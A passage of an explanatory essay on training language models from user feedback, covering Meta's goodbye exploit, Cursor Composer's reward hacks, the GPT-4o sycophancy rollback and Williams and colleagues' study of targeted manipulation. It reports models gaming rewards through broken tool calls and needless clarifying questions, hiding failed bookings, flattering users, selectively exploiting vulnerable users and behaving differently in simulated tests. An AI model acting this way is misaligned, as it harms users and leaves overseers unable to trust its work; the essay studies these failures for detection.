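Han and colleagues warn that reading replies by hand does not scale and is too coarse to catch subtler changes. They add that a reward defined by users is harder to interpret than one defined by researchers. Paid raters usually work from written guidelines, so a developer can compare the model's behaviour with those guidelines. Developers can't make this comparison when the reward comes from hearts left by users, who have no guidelines to follow.

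The team had prepared for one familiar exploit, padding replies to make them longer. They made sure that their reward model had only a weak preference for length, and the average reply length hardly changed after training. No one had planned to check for goodbyes, but once the readers had noticed them, counting the word "bye" was easy, much as OpenAI's staff could count goblins once they knew to look for them.

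Meta responded by limiting the weight on hearts. Han and colleagues also propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model gives the same reply a high score. They have not tested this, but it would probably stop farewells in the middle of a conversation. It would do less to reduce flattery, which annotators may also score highly.

The goodbye exploit was also easier to notice because, unusually, it worked against Meta's commercial interests. Han and colleagues worry that it could reduce long-term engagement, so the company had a business reason to fix it. If the model had instead learned to keep people talking, both hearts and engagement might have risen, and staff would have had less reason to read the transcripts with suspicion.

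### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live behaviour with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

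Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss. Cursor wanted Tab to avoid penalties by staying silent, but similar behaviour later became a problem in a more capable model.

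That model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains it. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts those responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark based on the company's own programming work. If the new version shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

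The updates are fast because the update rule relies on data from the model being updated, and older data make training more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. Training on real users also avoids the errors that simulated users would introduce. Jain notes that most language model developers, by contrast, release a new model only every few months.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Edit retention is a better measure of value than a heart reaction, because the programmer usually has to run the code and deal with any problems it causes.

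### Broken calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the discarded example brought no penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and Composer has a 30% chance of success. The expected reward for trying is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.40, while a broken call earns 0. With these rewards, breaking the call is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, trying is never worse than breaking the call. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the problem.

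The second exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead. A question is often the right response to a vague request, and a reviewer who read one such exchange might have praised Composer's caution. Cursor's staff noticed the pattern through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues chart how often Composer made edits and explain that the rate falls steeply without a correction. They changed the reward to keep the rate stable, but they don't give the new formula.

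Although a language model had written every question, the evidence for this exploit appeared only across many conversations. Cursor needed a statistic to tell caution from avoidance, whereas Meta's readers could recognise a misplaced goodbye from a single conversation.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to sustain, because real users have work to finish and each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for programming, where a user whose task is unfinished after a broken tool call or a third unnecessary question will probably complain or take over. It is much less plausible for flattery, which gives users nothing to complain about. They also claim that a higher reward means a better model, but this is true only if the reward measures what users want, and both exploits arose because it didn't.

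The account comes from Cursor, which sells the product it describes. Cursor chose which exploits to report, and does not say how long each one lasted or how many users encountered it. The account is good evidence that such exploits arise and that engineers can correct them, but weak evidence that fast retraining gets them noticed sooner, because showing that would require dates.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes similar problems with Copilot, a competing product. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, which can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Developers complained that this did not reflect their needs, and GitHub began to measure how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then put too many comments in its suggestions, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary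 ones. This is also a company's account of its own product, but it makes it seem less likely that Cursor's problems were peculiar to one reward formula.

### Monitoring at a larger scale

Cursor has since added checks that do not rely on live reactions. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it refrains from editing when the user has only asked a question. Together, the tests cover both sides of the earlier problem, since they should expose a model that always asks for clarification as well as one that always edits. During training in simulated sessions, staff also watched for unexpected habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to discourage them.

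Software can do some of the reading that Meta's researchers did by hand. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported that AI monitoring tools had helped staff find exploits in simulated tasks. In one type of task, Composer had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and it recovered part of the deleted code by working out the format of a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. These exploits leave a distinctive trail of commands, so a monitor can recognise them more easily than it can recognise a model asking slightly too many questions.

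Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in each. Good results in simulated tests before release are therefore not enough to show that a model will behave well with users, so the company still needs to monitor the live product.

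### What text and speed can both miss

A short cycle helps most with sudden problems. If the editing rate drops on Tuesday, staff have only a few recent changes to consider, and they can release a fix the same day. Facebook's ranking team lacked this advantage when complaints arrived months after launch.

Slow changes are harder to catch. Suppose each release makes some quality of the replies 0.1% worse, too little to detect by comparing it with the previous version. A release every five hours means 144 releases in 30 days, so the quality would fall by about 13% in a month (0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.87) even though every release had passed its check. To notice this, the company would have to keep an old version for comparison, or keep some users on it, as Facebook did in its two-year clickbait experiment. Outside auditors would find this even harder, because a week of testing could span more than 30 versions.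 Cursor is also considering versions tailored to particular organisations, so fewer users would be able to compare their experiences of the same model.

Users adapt too, and this can make a live test misleading. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example with two models that write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests. On difficult ones, the first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 70%. The second also writes better routine emails, which encourages its users to try something harder. Everyone starts with a routine request, but in the second round difficult requests make up one-ninth of those to the first model and eight-ninths of those to the second:

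First model: 8/9 × 90% + 1/9 × 30% ≈ 83%

Second model: 1/9 × 90% + 8/9 × 70% ≈ 72%

Averaged over both rounds, the first model succeeds 87% of the time and the second 81%. The first model would win an A/B test of success rates, although it is no better at any task and much worse at difficult ones.

Li points out that a model could raise its score in the same way, by steering people towards easy requests. It might end each reply by offering a simple follow-up task, or respond to hard requests in a way that discourages another attempt. Each offer would look helpful to someone reading the transcript. Frequent retraining would strengthen this behaviour, since every new batch of data would show a higher success rate. A company could detect it by reporting results separately for each kind of task and by running old and new models on the same prompts, provided it had divided the tasks finely enough.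 Li's analysis is theoretical, and she calls for measurements of how much users change their requests when a new model arrives.

Meta's largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer reply may comfort a lonely person, or it may encourage them to rely on the chatbot instead of their friends, and they might leave a heart in either case. Meta could see the warmth by reading the conversation and collect more hearts by releasing models more often, but it would need to know how those people fared afterwards to tell whether the warmth had helped them.

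## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta tested the models it trained on heart reactions with random groups of users, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave every ChatGPT user a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, that was trained partly on users' reactions. It flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The replacement was also too agreeable, and that problem took much longer to fix.

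### From release to rollback

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI says it began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. This reduced the flattery quickly because it needed no retraining. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

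OpenAI's shorter explanation from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". By 2 May the company was describing more serious behaviour than compliments, saying the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How small changes added up

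OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. These rewards measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next.

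Each of these changes had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not disclose what that signal was or how much its influence fell.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on clicks gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary reward has weight w and the clicks have the rest, the totals are:

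Frank answer: w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.3

Flattering answer: w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.9

The frank answer scores higher as long as w is above 0.6. Suppose w starts at 0.70 and three changes each lower it by 0.05. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.755 to 0.705, so a team testing the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.735 to 0.685, and training can then turn that small lead into a habit.

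OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their explanation is simpler. They write that teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both explanations attribute the problem to user feedback, but OpenAI's leaves more room for other causes. For example, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

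### What each check showed

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model seemed right to experienced staff | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
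| A/B test | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Positive |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because OpenAI had no such test for launches | None |

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and praising the user.

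The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the sycophancy before launch, as some Facebook staff had with the reaction weights.

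OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had responded well. The decision was defensible, since a few internal testers' unease about tone is weak evidence against the choices of a much larger group, and a company that always sided with its internal testers might build a model that suited only them. But the A/B test was flawed because it partly measured what OpenAI had trained the model to achieve.

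By April 2025, return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI, and HH did well on it. A spokeswoman told the Times that people come back because ChatGPT is useful to them, but flattery can also bring them back, so return visits are a less independent check than they might seem. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would not have stopped HH if the company had judged satisfaction by whether people returned.

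The programmer Simon Willison argued on his weblog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the staff who had tried the model. The lack of a sycophancy test was at least as serious, because a score might have given those staff stronger evidence than their impressions to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI could have had such a test, since its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

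### Why users noticed within days

ChatGPT had the same default personality for all of its roughly 500 million weekly users. Once HH reached all of them, anyone who found it strange could ask others whether they had seen the same thing. Two Facebook users who compared their feeds in 2018 would have found different posts and learned little about how Facebook ranked them.

The evidence was also easy to share, since a single reply could show the problem without any statistics. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Readers could repeat the test with a bad idea of their own.

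Regular users could also compare the update with the previous version, which they had used that same week. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and published few details, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that it had improved the model's personality. If the same flattery had been introduced gradually over a year of small releases, people would have had much less to react to.

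One likely reason HH did well in the A/B test is that the test added up clicks and visits, so a favourable average could hide a minority who disliked the flattery. After the launch, such users could explain their objection in public, but they were ChatGPT's most vocal users and may not have been typical. OpenAI did not mention a fall in ratings after the release in either of its accounts, and it is quite possible that most users still liked HH when the company removed it.

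### The version OpenAI went back to

In March 2025, before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the messages had put this new behaviour "on our radar".

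The company could have searched its users' conversations for more such cases, but its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. Some staff had worried about emotional dependence for years. In 2020 they had debated whether to let Replika, an app that offers chatbot companions, use OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there at the time, told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

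When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The comparison between the two versions, which had exposed HH's sycophancy, now made GG seem restrained, and OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced".

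### Reported crises and the question of cause

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI, which faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November.

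HH can't explain most of this, because it was the default for only a few days. Raine's conversations about suicide started before its release. El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*, drawing on CNN's review of the transcripts, describes a case from after the rollback. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery that threatened global security. Whenever he had doubts, ChatGPT gave him reasons to keep believing. His belief began to collapse when he put the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot.

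The transcripts are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and in Brooks's case the order of events makes it plausible that the replies sustained his belief. But they don't show what would have happened to the same person with a less agreeable model. We also can't estimate from 50 cases how often the chatbot contributed to a crisis, because reporters were looking for the worst cases, and some of the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week would have had a crisis during that period whatever it wrote to them.

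Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combined a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users with a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who are lonely or unwell may also use chatbots more often.

An A/B test would avoid that difficulty, but it is poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose each version goes to 100,000 people, and the old version's users have a one in 100,000 risk of a crisis during the test. If the new version doubles that risk, the company should expect one crisis in the old version's group and two in the new version's, a difference it could not distinguish from chance. The same test would measure a small change in thumbs-up clicks quite precisely.

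The evidence for a milder effect is better. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports on a Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science*, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right. This supports the idea that agreement can strengthen a belief, but falls far short of showing that agreement causes psychosis.

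### Sycophancy as a reason not to launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new models early. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

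The first major test of the promise was GPT-5, in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how staff scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early live tests, the GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These percentages are relative, so they don't show how often either model gave such replies.

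*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that making flattery less blatant is a real improvement in the short term, but warns that a model trained against visible flattery may learn a kind that people don't notice. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out if the program that scores the replies misses the same flattery that users miss.

Independent evidence suggests that GPT-5 was an incomplete improvement on GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. Two research assistants graded the replies. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, counting both frequency and strength. GPT-5 still flattered users and seldom contradicted them. The graders agreed only moderately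 with each other, but the main results were the same with either grader's scores.

Testing only single replies would have been misleading, because the models differed in when they suggested outside help. Both suggested it about as often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on, when someone drifting into delusion would need them more.

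The same audit showed a problem for outsiders who test models through the API, which lets software use a model directly. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better. An auditor who used only the API would have found an improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one chat users experienced. One API model also reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) extends the comparison to four newer models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using posts from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

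OpenAI continued to work on how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable users. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces a test for emotional reliance and reports that an October 2025 update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% by year's end.

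### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August. Many users objected, and within days Altman promised to keep it for paying customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI brought the model back because of these complaints, and it had also withdrawn one version of GPT-4o in April after users complained. OpenAI could tell from the complaints that people felt strongly about a change, but not whether the change was good for them.

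On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had some of its warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times puts daily users in the hundreds of millions, so the true number may have been several times higher. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model stayed available through the API. Some users set out to build their own copies.

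The objectors had tried the newer models and could explain what they missed, so their stated preference matched their behaviour. That is better evidence of value than a thumbs-up. But someone who had come to depend on a flattering companion would probably also have asked OpenAI to keep the model. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some socially isolated people practise social skills, while others might grieve for it as they would for a friend. Both groups would have made the same request.

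### Measurements of newer models

Recent figures come mostly from the developers. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gives Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and Opus 5 a score of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each average covers about 4,000 investigations. Reducing flattery may make needlessly discouraging or moralising replies more common. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to these "wet blanket" replies.

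OpenAI's published tests have moved towards emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy, so it doesn't show how the models would have done on the test that OpenAI promised after HH. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies met the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, a difference OpenAI does not consider statistically significant. On self-harm, the rate fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%.

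Live tests of GPT-5.6 showed no increase in undesirable replies on these topics, and OpenAI released it while promising to investigate why the results conflicted. OpenAI had a better basis for this launch than for the one in 2025, because the live tests counted bad replies as well as users' approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

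Flattery has not gone away. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people on the platform. On 29 October, Tom's Guide reports, OpenAI updated the model for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The update was meant to make replies shorter and less flattering, and to remove habits such as opening with praise for the question. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change.

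## An experiment in which two per cent of users were exploitable

People noticed the GPT-4o update within days partly because it flattered almost everyone. If a model misbehaved only with the few users who rewarded it, most people would have nothing to report. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation that training on user feedback can produce such a model. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom liked harmful replies.

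### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings. In each round, the current model replied to a sample of these openings, while a second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits products where users rate a single reply. They started the next round with the updated model and kept training until the ratings stopped rising.

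Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone. Its replies varied at random, and the loop reinforced whichever variations the simulated users liked.

### Four settings

In the first runs, every simulated user had a weakness that the model could exploit.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit the user was struggling with, such as gambling | Encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
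| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on actions | A good experience after the user tried something risky | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Before training, the model behaved well in almost every setting, though it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice on risky actions.

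In the booking setting, anyone could be exploited because users could not see the tool's error message. In therapy talk, exploitation depended on users wanting approval and rewarding it, which many real people would not do. Williams and colleagues therefore used therapy talk to test what happens when only some users are exploitable.

### How the model picked out the minority

Each therapy conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. For exploitable users (the paper calls them "gameable"), the notes implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users' notes implied that they made their own decisions. The simulator rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the bad habit only when the user was exploitable.

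Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged their habits and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. This was the best way to raise its ratings, because encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users and giving everyone appropriate advice would have displeased the rest.

The model could target gullible users without being told they were gullible. In one follow-up experiment, the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target users by their favourite colour even faster. In another, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

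However, half the users in these follow-ups were exploitable, and a small minority is harder to recognise from weak clues. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward with an exploitable user as it loses with anyone else. It then increases the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. When only 2% of users are exploitable, the odds against this are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among others to make a harmful reply worthwhile. Notes that separate the groups almost perfectly easily meet that threshold, but a few ambiguous sentences might not. The 2% result is therefore good evidence about a model with clear information on its users, but weaker evidence about one that has to guess.

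### What an average hides

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test of toxic language. Models trained only on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of therapy users had been exploitable, there was no difference in scores. The test questions came without notes about a vulnerable user, so they contained no cue for the model to misbehave. The researchers compare the harmful behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

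Reading real transcripts at random would be better, but could still fail. If the model harms every exploitable user and nobody else, then

pooled rate of harm = 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 0% = 2%

chance that 100 random transcripts contain no case = 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

A reviewer would need to read 149 transcripts to bring the chance of missing every exploitable user below 5%, and might then find only one bad reply and think it was an accident.

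Comparing the average rate of harmful replies from one version to the next could be misleading. Suppose the old version gave harmful replies to 3% of exploitable users and 3% of everyone else, and the new version gives them to every exploitable user and nobody else. The average falls from 3% to 2%, even though the rate among exploitable users rises from 3% to 100%.

Sampling by type of user helps even if the developer can only roughly identify vulnerable users. Suppose a crude filter selects 10% of users, including all the exploitable ones. Harmful replies would then make up 20% of that group's transcripts, and a random sample of 20 would contain no harmful replies only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). A tester can also send the same message with two different user profiles. When the researchers did this, the model supported a harmful plan for one profile and argued against it for the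 other.

Whoever grades the transcripts also needs information about the user. In an exploratory test on health and financial advice, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that the safety score for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 when the graders could see the users' circumstances. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem with their measure, which often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless the grading model's input showed that the user was gullible.

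None of this helps unless someone thinks of the right way to divide users, and few developers would sort transcripts by favourite colour. Williams and colleagues instead suggest inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, because those prompts contain whatever cues the model has learned. Only the developer has that data.

### Remedies that moved the problem

The researchers tried adding ordinary safety data, including the hh-rlhf comparisons, to every round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it had little effect on the harmful behaviour. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the added data had fixed the problem.

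They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In three versions, it followed a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale with a strict limit. In a fourth, they trained the model against the flagged replies instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

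In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. Users would also find this harder to detect, because someone who decides to stay at home may never suspect the chatbot, whereas someone with a non-existent hotel reservation finds out by the time they arrive.

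In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through. The filter was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even in 2024. A stronger one would probably catch more, but training would still reward whatever it missed.

### Reasons that follow the reward

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from the user. The models had not used a scratchpad during training, but their reasoning still almost always supported the behaviour that training had rewarded, usually on the grounds that it was good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it.

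The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. It makes manipulation harder for a developer to catch by reading the model's reasoning, because a harmful reply may come with a caring explanation. Still, in some scratchpads the model openly planned to exploit the user's dependence, although explicitly harmful motives were rare.

These examples show what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it arrived at the reply. The instructions also told it to keep asking itself why it had its goals until it reached "the root of your motivation". The researchers chose this extreme wording because milder versions produced vague answers, but it may also have encouraged elaborate excuses.

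### Does a rater's anonymity protect the user?

Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't learn to flatter one rater and be frank with another. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

The main exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves, as some did for Anthropic in 2022, because what they type reveals something about them. Otherwise the argument seems right about training, but it applies less afterwards, when a company puts a model trained on anonymous ratings into a product that remembers its users.

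Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested what such memories do. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models either the conversations or a short profile extracted from them. The models gave advice on ten situations adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

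| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Knowledge of the user can't explain all of this. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic when given unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have mattered more than their contents.

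How a product stores memories can also affect how often a model adopts a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial conversations in which a user defended a mistaken view, then asked models a related question. GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions when given the full conversation, and on 41.2% when given only the notes kept by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%. Mem0 tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's corrections. If the user had admitted the mistake, Mem0 recorded that too, and the problem mostly went away.

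*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions designed to expose sycophancy caused by memories. This shows that nearly all the models had the weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail.

Some evidence points the other way. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of users. The models became more emotionally supportive, but when asked for personal advice they were more likely to challenge how the user framed the problem. On posts from the same Reddit forum, they held users responsible about as often as before. In debates, they became more open to the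 user's position. Personalisation did not systematically increase agreement on factual questions.

The results probably differ in large part because the models were given different information. A random list of personality traits seldom reveals what someone hopes to hear, whereas a profile drawn from their conversations might. Kelley and Riedl also didn't tell the models to use the descriptions.

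The studies suggest that memory often makes models more agreeable, though how much varies greatly with the model and the memory system. None of them shows a model learning from feedback which users to exploit. For that, training would have to link ratings to information about the people who gave them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a step in that direction, a reward model that reads a user's stored memories and learns from users' preferences how much those memories should influence a reply. The aim is partly to avoid intrusive or sycophantic personalisation. But if some users prefer to have their weaknesses indulged, the reward model has the information it needs to learn that too.

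### Recommenders and changing preferences

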